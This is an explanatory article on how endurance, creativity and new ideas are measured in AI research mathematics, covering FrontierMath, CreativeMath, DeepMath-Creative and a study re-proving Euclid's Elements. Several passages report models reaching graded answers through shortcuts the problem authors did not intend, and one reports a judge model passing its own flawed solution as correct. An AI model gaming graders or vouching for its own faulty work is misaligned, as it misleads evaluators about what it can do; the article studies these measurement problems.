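# Measuring endurance, creativity and new ideas in AI research mathematics

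## Mathematical research, endurance, creativity and new ideas

Mathematical research means answering unsolved questions about numbers, shapes and other abstract structures, and working out which questions are worth the effort. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work, using computers to help with calculations. AI systems, mainly large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text), now do part of it.

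AI has improved quickly at mathematics. Skuse's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* recounts that in 2020 OpenAI's model GPT-3 still struggled with exercises fit for a bright schoolchild. By 2025 experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the most prestigious school competition. According to Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* (2026), it became clear around the middle of May 2026 that AI could solve some of the hardest problems in existence. In September an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In November, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the model Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of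 prime numbers. There is now little doubt that AI can do research mathematics, but it is still unclear which abilities it uses, and anyone who wants to predict what these systems will do next needs to know. A proof may come from thousands of correct steps in a row, an approach that no expert had thought of trying, a forgotten paper, or a very large number of quick attempts.

### From a question to a theorem

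A conjecture is a statement that somebody has reason to believe but nobody has proved. For example, the formula n² + n + 41, which goes back to Leonhard Euler, gives 41, 43, 47 and 53 when n is 0, 1, 2 and 3. These numbers are all prime, meaning that each is divisible only by 1 and itself. The next dozen values are prime too, so it is natural to conjecture that every value is.

A proof is a chain of reasoning that rules out exceptions. For example, the sum of two odd numbers is always even, because any two odd numbers have the form 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, and their sum is 2(a + b + 1). This argument covers infinitely many cases. A counterexample is a single object that makes a general statement false. The number n = 41 is a counterexample to the conjecture about Euler's formula, because 41 divides each of the three terms and therefore divides their total.

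*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes discovery, proof and refutation as a loop in which each feeds the others, and work on Euler's formula went through that loop more than once. The counterexample suggests a better question, whether any polynomial with whole-number coefficients gives only primes. The trick with 41 can be adapted to prove that none does, apart from trivial ones that give the same prime every time. Mathematicians also had to explain why the first forty values of Euler's formula, from n = 0 to n = 39, are all prime, and this took a new concept. In the nineteenth century they studied number systems that include square roots of negative numbers, and found that in most of them a number can split into basic factors in more than one way. In the 1910s G. Rabinowitsch proved that the run of forty primes is equivalent to the splitting being unique in the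 system built on √−163, which is one of the few where it is.

Proving or refuting a conjecture is only one part of mathematical research. Mathematicians also choose the question, form the conjecture, make the definitions it needs, check the argument, and explain it well enough for others to use. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), eleven mathematicians in all, set AI systems ten questions from their own unpublished work. They hold that most of the important parts of modern research lie in working out what the question is and building a framework for it. Their example is the Poincaré conjecture, on how to recognise a three-dimensional sphere. Grigori Perelman proved it, but only after William Thurston had found a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had invented a new kind of dynamics to describe how they change. The eleven mathematicians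 nonetheless limited their own questions to proving well-formed statements, because that stage is the most measurable. Tests of AI mathematics usually have the same limit, so they do not measure how well a system finds questions or builds theory, which means creating definitions and frameworks that organise a subject or make new problems approachable.

### Three abilities, one formula

Endurance is the ability to reach a correct result through a long chain of dependent reasoning steps, noticing and fixing one's own errors along the way. Creativity is the ability to find an approach that is useful for the problem and not obvious to experts. A new idea is a concept, method, construction or question that is new to the mathematical literature, not just to the person or system that had it.

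Euler's formula separates them nicely. To prove that the first forty values are prime, one can divide each value by every prime up to 37, a few hundred small divisions in all. That takes endurance and next to no creativity: a single slip can spoil the proof, but no step calls for a decision. The counterexample n = 41 is the reverse. It takes one line, and someone who spots it has hardly anything to calculate. Someone who doesn't can plod upward from zero and will reach a failure, 40² + 40 + 41 = 41², on the forty-first try. And the explanation through √−163 had to wait for a concept that Euler's generation lacked. (An expert today would see the trick with 41 at once, so by the strict definition it is creative only on a beginner's scale.)

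Creativity is difficult to measure from results alone because a person can find the same correct counterexample through persistence or with a clever trick. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (1994) described a purer case in *Precis of The creative mind*. In a triangle ABC with AB equal to AC, the angles at B and C are equal. The usual proof draws a line from A to the base and compares the two halves. An early geometry program by Herbert Gelernter drew no line. It compared triangle ABC with triangle ACB, the same triangle with its corners in a different order, and found two sides and the angle between them equal, which completed the proof. Pappus had written down the same elegant proof in the fourth century. However, Pappus imagined lifting the triangle out of the plane and setting it down the other way round, whereas the program stored a triangle as a list of three letters, could not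 represent a third dimension, and found the proof by brute-force search. Boden concluded that one must look at the process as well as the product before ascribing creativity.

That conclusion is open to challenge, because a mathematician who needs the theorem has it however it was found, and most definitions of creativity look at the product. The process matters more for predicting later performance. Brute search works on a triangle but fails once the combinations multiply, while looking at a figure from one dimension up also helps with other problems. Two systems that give identical answers today may therefore do very differently on harder questions.

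### Why creativity resists a number

Psychologists widely define a creative product as one that is both new and valuable, and they call this the standard definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023). Novelty alone is not enough, since a meaningless string of letters can be new. The value condition matters a great deal in mathematics because new theorems can be true but worthless, such as the product of two fifty-digit numbers that nobody has multiplied before.

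However, some philosophers drop the condition. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird argue that an elaborate device can be creative even if it fails at its purpose. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours suffice for any map is a similar case in mathematics. It was wrong, so a test that gives marks only for correct final proofs would give it none, but the computer-assisted proof that succeeded in 1976 used its central method.

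Kim and Runco (2026), in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, propose measuring creativity as a weighted geometric mean of novelty and value. With equal weights, this is the square root of their product. An idea rated 0.9 for novelty and 0.1 for value then scores 0.3, where an ordinary average would give 0.5, and an idea with no value scores zero. This fits the standard definition, which requires both novelty and value. Someone still has to supply the two ratings, which is the difficult part.

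Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, calls an idea P-creative (psychologically creative) if it is valuable and new to the person who had it, and H-creative (historically creative) if, in addition, nobody in history had it before. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, and whichever of them came second was still P-creative. Boden concedes in *Creativity in a Nutshell* that historical novelty is only ever novelty "so far as we know", and historians keep finding that someone had a famous idea earlier. Psychological novelty is no easier to establish for a machine, because what is new to a model depends on what its training text contained, and outsiders can seldom inspect that text. Abouzaid and colleagues add that AI systems have become so good at searching the literature, and at translating questions from one form into another, that it is hard to tell whether a system has solved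 a problem or found an existing solution.

Boden argues that no purely scientific procedure can identify creativity, because being valuable is part of what "creative" means, and deciding what is valuable takes a social judgment. The criteria for value are more stable in science than in fashion or art, but scientists still have bitter disputes, and good ideas can be recognized late. A mathematical test that rates value therefore depends on experts, who are few and may disagree.

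Boden also sorts creativity into three kinds by how the idea comes about. The first is combining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as physicists did when they compared the atom to the solar system. The second is exploring a conceptual space, a style of thinking with its own rules, and finding something the rules already allowed, such as an unplayed combination in chess. The third is transforming the space by changing a rule. Nikolai Lobachevsky and others did this to geometry when they dropped Euclid's fifth axiom, about parallel lines, which allowed figures that had been impossible before. Boden holds that even the most original scientists spend nearly all their time exploring, so the three kinds don't form a simple ranking.

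Each of these three kinds of creativity is hard to score. A program can generate endless combinations, but picking the interesting ones is hard. Boden admits that there is no clear-cut line between exploring and transforming, because any change of rule, however trivial, makes something possible that wasn't before, and somebody has to judge whether the change was superficial or fundamental. Some researchers go further and treat transformation as exploration among possible sets of rules.

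The BACON programs, which Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues began developing in the 1970s, recovered Ohm's law and Kepler's third law from old experimental data. But their designers had primed them to look for mathematical relationships, starting with the simplest. In Boden's view, the real breakthrough of Galileo and his successors was to ask whether nature follows mathematical patterns at all. Similarly, a test that supplies the question cannot show whether a system could have come up with it.

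### Whether a test measures the ability it names

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, since nobody can observe intelligence or a personality trait directly. They say a test has construct validity if its score is evidence about the ability it is meant to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, break a benchmark (a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule) into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a well-known set of school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. The task can fail to represent the phenomenon, and the metric can fail to measure success at the task. For example, if a benchmark borrows its questions from an exam that bans calculators, the examiners will have chosen numbers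 that keep the arithmetic easy, and the score won't predict performance on problems with awkward numbers.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78 per cent came with a definition of what they measured, but the reviewers classed 47.8 per cent of those definitions as contested. Only 53.4 per cent of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The definition of creativity is also disputed, which makes it harder to measure.

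Two checks help show whether tests of endurance and creativity measure separate abilities. Different tests of endurance should rank systems alike (convergent validity), and a test of endurance should not merely reproduce the ranking from a test of creativity (discriminant validity). The second check is difficult with language models because a model's size can affect its scores on both tests. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) applied the statistical models that psychologists use for human abilities to a large collection of benchmark results, and the dominant "ability" looked like a proxy for model size. Once Kearns accounted for size separately, the remaining abilities were easier to interpret and better predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks. The data covered general reasoning tasks, which are very different from research mathematics,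 but the same caution applies. If one system comes first on both endurance and creativity, that result does little to show that the two tests measure different things.

Contamination occurs when the material a model was trained on or can look up contains a solution, or much of it. A test of reasoning then becomes a test of memory or search. Saturation occurs when the best systems score so high that a test no longer distinguishes between them. MATH, a 2021 set of 12,500 competition problems, became saturated in about three years. Skuse reports that the best models scored 5 per cent at first, a typical computer science PhD student scored around 40, and OpenAI's o1 reached 94.8 in 2024. Because of these two problems, testers have moved towards questions whose answers are unpublished or unknown.

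The conditions of a test matter as much as its questions. Many results come from a model inside a harness, software that splits up a task, checks work and calls the model many times. Any endurance shown is then that of the model and harness together. In a one-shot test, the system gets the problem once, with no further human input. Abouzaid and colleagues ran their preliminary trials that way and expected that some back-and-forth would have produced better answers. The budget is the money, computation or time that a system may spend on one attempt, and a large budget can make brute-force search look like insight. The denominator is the total number of problems attempted. It is needed to calculate a success rate, since ten solutions could come from twelve attempts or ten thousand.

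Somebody also has to decide whether a proof is right. Formalization, the rewriting of a statement or proof in a language that a computer can check, relieves human referees of much of this work. In Lean, a programming language designed for this purpose, the claim that Euler's formula sometimes fails is written `¬ ∀ n : ℕ, Nat.Prime (n^2 + n + 41)`, which means that n² + n + 41 is not prime for every natural number n. A core program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and from earlier results. It accepts routine and clever proofs alike, so a Lean certificate establishes that a proof is correct but doesn't show whether it is creative. Experts must still check that the formal statement means what everyone takes it to mean, as Yates (2026) pointed out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. For example, subtraction of natural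 numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a careless translation can turn a false statement into a true one.

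## FrontierMath and its hours of insight and execution

FrontierMath is a collection of hard, unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Unlike most benchmarks, it included a record of why each problem is hard, with estimates of how long an expert would need to find the key ideas and how long to carry them out. The first estimate is close to creativity and the second to endurance, so FrontierMath offered an early chance to measure the two separately.

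### How the benchmark works

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that FrontierMath currently has 338 problems. Twelve are public, and Epoch keeps the rest private to make contamination less likely. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 has 43 research-level problems. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. In *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, henry (2026) writes that the Tier 4 contributors were mostly professors and postdocs. Each spent a few weeks on a small research project and condensed the result into one question that a program could grade.

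The program checks only the final answer. A model submits a short Python function, which often returns a whole number or an exact algebraic expression, and gets one point if the value is right and none otherwise. Before submitting, the model can reason and run Python code, with each run limited to thirty seconds and the whole attempt to one million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

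The olympiad coach Evan Chen, writing as vEnhance (2024) in *FrontierMath*, compared this design with school competitions. A good competition problem needs a creative insight, little calculation after that, and no specialised knowledge. FrontierMath keeps the first requirement and reverses the other two, since a computer can calculate quickly and look things up. The heavier calculation also makes short answers workable. Olympiad answers are often easy to guess and hard to prove, but a problem that needs a serious algorithm can have an answer nobody would guess. Chen had the impression that the organisers ruthlessly rejected guessable problems.

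For Tier 4, Epoch offered mathematicians $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's model o4-mini could not solve. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* describes a weekend in 2025 when thirty of them met in Berkeley and eventually found ten such problems. Each may have been too hard for o4-mini because it required an unusual idea or a long calculation, and the tier number doesn't show which.

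### Two ten-hour problems

In the 2024 paper that introduced FrontierMath, Elliot Glazer and colleagues describe three separate ratings for each problem, which were meant to be more informative than a single one. Background is the level of knowledge a problem requires. Creativity is the number of hours an expert would need to find the key ideas, and execution is the hours needed to get from those ideas to the answer.

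Suppose problems A and B each take an expert ten hours. Problem A is a counting question that looks hopeless until the expert sees, after eight hours, that the objects correspond to paths on a grid. Counting the paths takes the other two. In problem B, the expert settles on the right method within two hours and then spends eight working through special cases, where any mistake can make the answer wrong. A single difficulty rating would be the same for both problems.

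A hypothetical test has a hundred problems like A, a hundred like B, and a hundred easier ones, C, which each take two hours of insight and two of execution. A system solves 75 of the C problems, 60 of the A problems and 20 of the B problems, so its odds of success (successes per failure) are 3, 1.5 and 0.25. Six extra hours of insight (from C to A) halve the odds, while six extra hours of execution (from C to B) divide them by twelve, so this system is short of endurance. Another system that solved 20 of the A problems and 60 of the B problems could have the same total score but be short of insight instead.

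On real problems, where the hours vary, a statistician could fit the equation

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × (insight hours) − c × (execution hours),

where p is the probability of success. In the example, b is about 0.12 and c about 0.41. The method needs problems on which the two ratings differ. If authors give every hard problem a high rating for both, the data cannot show which one causes the failures. Python access is a further complication, because eight hours of special cases for a person may be a thirty-second script for a model.

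### What the ratings showed

Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, published in October 2025, gave a simpler analysis. Google commissioned the study, but Epoch kept editorial control. It compared a Google model's successes with problem authors' ratings for background, precise execution and creativity, this time all on a scale of 1 to 5. The correlation with success was −0.22 for background, −0.24 for precision and −0.09 for creativity. Zero would mean no relation, and −1 would mean the strongest possible link between higher ratings and failure. If creativity ratings had no bearing on success, chance would still produce a correlation as strong as −0.09 about 7 times in 100. Most other models Epoch had tested showed a similar pattern.

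Taken at face value, these figures suggest that creativity was hardly an obstacle. Epoch's alternative explanation is that knowledge can substitute for creativity, since someone who knows the literature has less to invent. One contributor believed that a formula in his problem had never appeared anywhere, until an AI model found it in slides he had written and forgotten.

The ratings may also not be very good. An author who estimates the hours of insight already has the insight, often after weeks of research, and has to imagine not having it. The estimate also depends on which expert the author has in mind, because a specialist may recognise at once what an expert in a neighbouring field would take days to find. Mathematicians also misjudge the difficulty of unsolved problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which introduces a separate collection of such problems, warns that past estimates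 have often turned out wrong after somebody found a surprisingly simple proof. At the Berkeley meeting, Ken Ono of the University of Virginia posed what he considered a good PhD-level problem, and o4-mini solved it in about ten minutes. Epoch itself said that the weak correlations reflect how hard it is to standardise these concepts.

Repeated attempts can also separate the abilities, without ratings. Suppose a solution has k steps and a model gets each one right independently with probability p. The whole attempt then succeeds with probability pᵏ. If k = 10 and p = 1/2, that is 1 in 1,024, and about 709 attempts give an even chance of at least one success. A model that has the right ideas but makes slips will therefore succeed eventually if it can keep trying, while a model that lacks an idea may keep failing.

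Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) tried this with GPT-5 on Tiers 1–3. A single run solved 29 per cent of the problems on average, and 32 runs together solved 46 per cent. The gains shrank as runs were added, and going from 16 runs to 32 added only 1.5 percentage points. Epoch then gave GPT-5 a hundred more attempts at each of ten problems it had never solved, and it solved none. These failures look more like missing ideas or knowledge than careless slips, although a hundred attempts cannot rule out a success rate of one in a thousand. Missing knowledge was probably part of the problem, since ChatGPT Agent, which Epoch singled out for its web search, solved 14 problems that no other system had.

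### Right answers without the intended idea

All these analyses count correct answers, and a model can reach a correct answer without the idea that the problem's author had in mind. For example, suppose some points on a circle are all joined to each other by straight lines, and no three lines cross at the same spot inside. With one to five points, the lines cut the disc into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, but the doubling stops at six points, which give 31. A solver can get 31 without understanding the geometry by fitting a fourth-degree polynomial to the first five values, and the same polynomial gives the right answer for a hundred points, 3,926,176. The intended idea would be that each crossing comes from exactly one choice of four points, which explains why the formula has degree four. A program that checks only the number gives both solutions full marks.

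Epoch AI asked fourteen mathematicians to read 29 raw reasoning records from OpenAI's o3-mini-high, 13 of which ended in a correct answer. Most of the 13 were legitimate solutions, but a substantial minority involved some of what Epoch calls "cheesing". In one, the model formed a correct conjecture and used it to compute the answer without trying to prove it. The mathematicians thought the model was extremely knowledgeable but short on creativity. One complained that it had a small number of favourite ideas and made no real progress once it had used them up.

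Proof-based problems made the gap easier to see. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reported that, as far as its author knew, the same model could not solve any recent problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad, despite its great scores on FrontierMath. For the Deep Think study, Epoch chose two problems from the 2024 olympiad, one requiring creativity and the other an intricate proof. Deep Think attempted each ten times and solved neither.

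The creative problem concerns a snail that must cross a grid of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. Every row except the first and last contains one hidden monster, and no column has more than one. Meeting a monster sends the snail back to the start, but it remembers where the monster was. The question is how many attempts guarantee a crossing, and the surprising answer is three. The snail uses its first attempt to find the monster in the second row. If that monster is not at the edge of the grid, the snail can step around it on either side and then go straight down the column beneath it, which can contain no other monster. The monster in the third row can block only one of the two ways around, so at most one more attempt fails. A monster at the edge needs a separate trick. Deep Think answered "three" four times out of ten, which would have earned it 40 per cent from a FrontierMath-style grader,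 but its reasoning was completely incorrect each time.

Epoch concluded that Deep Think had limited creativity. The mathematician Dan Romik, who tested it on research tasks, was impressed by its grasp of subtle concepts but thought it lacked the originality of a good human mathematician. The report he requested on a famous open problem was a useful survey but had no original ideas for solving it. The model they tested was from 2025, and others have since far surpassed it.

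Later models kept finding shortcuts as their scores rose. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved two problems by the combinatorialist Jay Pantone, as earlier models had, with valid solutions that used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a Tier 4 problem that GPT-5.4 Pro was the first to solve, apparently because it found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. Finding the right paper is useful in research, but the problem's author meant to test a different ability. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved, which was also by Pantone. According to henry, Pantone said the solution was quite close to his own. That similarity is better evidence of mathematical insight than the score, though it covers only one problem.

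### A human baseline

Human performance is a natural check on whether the hours are accurate. In 2025 Epoch AI gathered about forty strong mathematics undergraduates and subject experts at MIT. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that they formed eight teams, each with four and a half hours to work on 23 problems, and could use the internet but not generative AI. The average team solved 19 per cent of the problems, and o4-mini solved 22 per cent, or five problems. At least one team solved about 35 per cent of the problems, including all five that o4-mini solved.

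Neither human figure is a fair baseline. No team had experts in all four of the advanced subjects, which lowered the average. Pooling the teams gave people up to eight attempts at each problem, while the model had one. Epoch also reweighted the results to match the mix of tiers in the full benchmark. That gave about 30 per cent for the average team and 52 per cent for the pool, but the same adjustment predicted 37 per cent for o4-mini, which had actually scored 19. Problems within a tier evidently varied a lot in difficulty.

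The competition provides little evidence about endurance. A team of five had a combined 22.5 working hours, or about one hour per problem, while a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours.

### The 2026 correction and the latest scores

Epoch AI originally estimated that 7 per cent of the problems contained errors. In May 2026, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June, after human review, Epoch released a second version that changed or removed 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42 per cent. It changed 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed five from Tiers 1–3 and seven from Tier 4.

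These errors matter for the earlier analyses as well as for the scores. If the answer key is wrong, a correct solution counts as a failure however creative the problem is, which would tend to weaken the correlations in the Deep Think study. Mistakes in the problem statements could do the same. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that several models had correctly answered a public problem as written, but the statement was wrong. The October 2025 study of repeated attempts found that at least one model had solved 57 per cent of the problems in Tiers 1–3 at least once, and it estimated that about 20 per cent were out of reach. It allowed for errors in 10 per cent of problems, but the review led Epoch to correct or remove about 43 per cent of the problems in those tiers. Some of the problems that looked too hard may just have had wrong answers in the key.

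The models ranked similarly on the corrected problems, but all scored higher. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in the lead in June, with 87 per cent on Tiers 1–3 and 88 per cent on Tier 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* then reported that Astra scored 98 per cent on Tier 4, equivalent to 40 of the 41 private problems. According to henry, Epoch declared the tier saturated after Astra also solved the last unsolved problem.

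OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems and solutions, so contamination is a reasonable worry. Epoch checked for it with GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25 per cent of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had and 55 per cent of those that Epoch had withheld. On Tiers 1–3 the model did better on the problems that OpenAI had, but neither difference was statistically significant. These results show no sign that access helped, though with so few problems only a large effect would have been detectable.

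### After saturation

A score of 40 out of 41 shows that a system can reliably answer questions that take experts days, provided that the answer is already known and a program can check it. The score does not show what proportions of insight, knowledge and computation those questions demand. One failure is also too few to fit the equation for insight and execution hours, which needs a spread of successes and failures. Testers could make the system fail more often by cutting its budget or taking Python away, but they would then be measuring it under a handicap. Success on a problem that takes experts days also does not show that a system could sustain a project for months.

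In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026), Greg Burnham of Epoch AI argues that the classic format for reasoning benchmarks is no longer useful. He describes this format as text-only tasks with easily graded answers, which human experts can do in several hours and still do better than AI. He argues that new benchmarks must give up at least one of these features.

For mathematics, dropping the text-only rule probably matters least, though Burnham sees plenty of room in tasks that go beyond text. When Epoch staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the manual first used each one, the best model scored around 40 per cent. Longer tasks would test endurance more. Burnham suggests writing a C compiler as good as those in common use, or playing a long series of card games in which a player has to learn from earlier rounds.

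Giving up human superiority means using problems nobody has solved, as Epoch now does in FrontierMath: Open Problems and FrontierMath Erdős. No author has a solution in mind, so nobody has to guess how long the insight should take. Each success is worth studying on its own, but a failure is harder to interpret because the problem may be too hard for anyone.

The remaining option is to accept answers that are hard to grade. Burnham takes as his model the 2025 olympiad, where the official judges marked AI proofs by the same criteria as human ones. He recommends using other settings where people already judge each other's work. Expert judges take more time and money than a Python script, but they can read the argument and check whether the snail's third attempt works.

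## Tests that ask for a different solution

FrontierMath checks only the final answer, so its scores don't show whether a solution was inventive or routine. Some researchers have tried to score creativity more directly by comparing AI solutions with known ones. They count a solution as novel if it is correct and differs from those already known.

### CreativeMath

Ye, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Creativity of LLMs in Proposing Novel Solutions to Mathematical Problems*, built a collection called CreativeMath, which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2025. It has 6,469 competition problems and 14,223 solutions from Art of Problem Solving, a website where competitors post their answers. The test used 400 of the problems, fifty from each of eight competitions, ranging from a middle-school contest to the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each trial has four steps:

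1. The model receives a problem with some of its known solutions and has to write a different one.
2. Three judge models decide whether the new solution is correct, and all three must agree.
3. The judges compare it with the solutions the model saw, and a majority decides whether it is different.
4. If it is, they also compare it with any known solutions the model did not see.

A solution counts as different if it uses another method, takes significantly different steps, makes other assumptions, is more general, or is much simpler or more complicated. A problem with several known solutions gave several trials, with one solution shown, then two, and so on. That made 605 trials in all. Ten models took the test, all from 2024 and long since superseded. These are the results for four of them:

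| Model (2024) | Correct | Correct and different | Different, as a share of correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69.9% | 66.9% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 58.8% | 48.8% | 82.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59.8% | 44.6% | 74.6% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 30.1% | 49.5% |

GPT-4o had the best score of the ten models on the MATH benchmark, but half of its correct solutions repeated an approach it had just seen. This suggests that the test measures something other than accuracy. That may not be creativity, since staying close to a correct solution is also a safe way to get the answer right.

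An example in the appendix shows how the judging can fail. The question asks for the largest power of 2 that divides 13⁴ − 11⁴. The number is 13,920, or 32 × 435, so the answer is 32. Of the four known solutions, two factor the expression, one applies a standard lemma about exponents, and one computes the number and tests the options. Gemini 1.5 Pro worked with remainders, which is a sensible alternative, but it calculated the remainder of 11² on division by 32 as 5 instead of 25. It concluded that 32 does not divide the number, then gave 32 as the answer anyway. All three judges, including Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, passed this solution as correct and novel.

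Ye and colleagues asked the judges only whether the new solution led to the same result as the known ones. This is a weak check for olympiad proofs, because the problem usually states the result. Averaged over the ten models, 83 per cent of the accepted solutions to USA Mathematical Olympiad problems counted as different, compared with 55 per cent in the middle-school contest. Ye and colleagues think harder problems encourage creativity, but loose marking could produce the same pattern, because an invalid proof is unlikely to resemble any of the known correct ones.

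They also found that about 95 per cent of the novel solutions matched no known human solution. But 246 of the 400 problems had only one known solution, so solutions to those problems were compared with a single post on a website.

*CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reused the test on other models and checked the judging against people's judgements. Its correctness judge was right 91 per cent of the time. Human raters agreed only moderately about novelty, with a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

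### Counting strategies

In a newer test, people decide in advance which solutions belong together. For *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted the posted solutions to 80 American competition problems into 217 strategies. One problem is to find how many towers of eight cubes a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes, leaving one out. A solver can add the counts for a missing red, blue or green cube, which gives 280 + 420 + 560 = 1,260. Or the solver can put the missing cube on top, which turns each tower into exactly one arrangement of all nine cubes, and count the 9!/(2! 3! 4!) = 1,260 arrangements. Yang and colleagues counted these as two strategies. They grouped the first with a third solution, by inclusion–exclusion, which starts from all possible colourings and subtracts the bad ones.

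Four models from late 2025 and early 2026 solved between 95 and 100 per cent of the problems. When Yang and colleagues asked for as many distinct strategies as possible, each model found between 46 and 69 per cent of those on the human list. Together the models also produced 50 valid strategies that were not on the list. This comparison sets one response from one model against what a whole community had posted over the years, so the shortfall may not show a lack of flexibility. Nobody measured how many of the 217 strategies a single strong competitor would find.

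### Asking for a construction

The DeepMath team, founded at Tongji University, divides mathematical creativity into three dimensions in *DeepMath-Creative* (2025). These are new concepts, such as the group in algebra; new methods, such as the calculus of variations; and new examples, such as Karl Weierstrass's function that is continuous everywhere and differentiable nowhere.

The benchmark tests only new examples. The team argues that people arrive at concepts and methods in unstructured ways that leave little data, and that original concepts are very hard to tell from reworked old ones. An example is concrete, and an expert can check it. The team's later paper, *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?* (2026), examines whether models can pose research problems.

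Most of the 179 problems, which are at undergraduate and master's level, ask the model to prove a statement or refute it with a counterexample. One asks whether a function can be differentiable at exactly five points. One such function equals (x−1)²(x−2)²(x−3)²(x−4)²(x−5)² when x is rational and 0 when x is irrational. At 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the squared factors give it a slope of zero, and everywhere else it is discontinuous and so has no slope. The model QwQ-32B wrote a long, repetitive answer to this problem and never reached a conclusion.

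Mathematicians marked the answers by hand. A model got no points for choosing the wrong direction (such as trying to prove a false statement), half a point for the right direction with a flawed argument, and one point for a complete solution. The best of the five models, OpenAI's o3-mini, got full marks on 133 problems, or 74 per cent. QwQ-32B came last, with 93. The results are from early 2025, and current models are far stronger.

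The DeepMath team concluded that the successes probably came from recombining memorised patterns. That may be right, but the marks cannot show it, because the scoring scheme gives no points for originality. The squares in the five-point example are a standard trick, and a student would hand in the same function whether they remembered the trick or invented it.

### Re-proving Euclid

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, measured how AI proofs differ from human ones without asking the models for a different proof. They had AI models prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, and compared the results each proof cites with those cited in Thomas Heath's English edition. For each proposition, the model got the statement and a list of everything it was allowed to cite, but no human proof. Claude Opus 4.6 went through all the propositions three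 times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each.

The comparison uses Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Euclid and Pappus proved in different ways that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles. A proof along Euclid's lines might cite Postulate 2 (extending a line), Proposition 3 (copying a length) and Proposition 4 (two triangles match if two sides and the angle between them do). Pappus's proof, which compares the triangle with its own mirror image, needs only Proposition 4. The two lists share one item out of three, so their similarity is about 0.33. A more detailed version of Euclid's proof might also cite Postulate 1, Common Notion 3 and the definition of an isosceles triangle. Its list would share three items out of six with the first list, a similarity of 0.5, although the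 argument is the same.

To separate fussiness from real differences, Li and colleagues had an AI judge sort the proofs into four categories, and two of the authors checked a sample:

- **P, perfect match:** the citations are the same as Heath's.
- **G, granularity difference:** the proof goes through the same key conclusions but cites them in more or less detail.
- **D, path difference:** the proof is valid and takes another route.
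- **E, error:** the proof has a logical defect.

The three Opus runs had 26 errors in 1,395 proofs, and the model fixed all of them when told what was wrong. In the final count, 68 per cent of the Opus proofs were in G, 27 per cent in D and 5 per cent in P. The average similarity was 0.68 between two Opus runs and 0.37 between an Opus run and Heath. About 40 per cent of Opus's citations went to definitions, postulates and common notions, compared with 13 per cent of Heath's. Li and colleagues call this style "building from the ground up". Some of the gap exists because Heath leaves many basic steps uncited, but when Opus cited earlier propositions, it also went further back than Heath did. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established results made almost no difference.

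### Different by which measure?

Whether two proofs count as different depends heavily on the measure. Nikolaou (2026), in *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?*, tried 19 measures on five formal proofs that there are infinitely many primes. One was Euclid's, which multiplies a finite list of primes and adds 1 to get a number with a new prime factor, and two were rewritten versions of it. The other two were Christian Goldbach's, which uses a sequence of numbers that share no prime factors, and Hillel Furstenberg's, which uses topology, the study of continuity and open sets.

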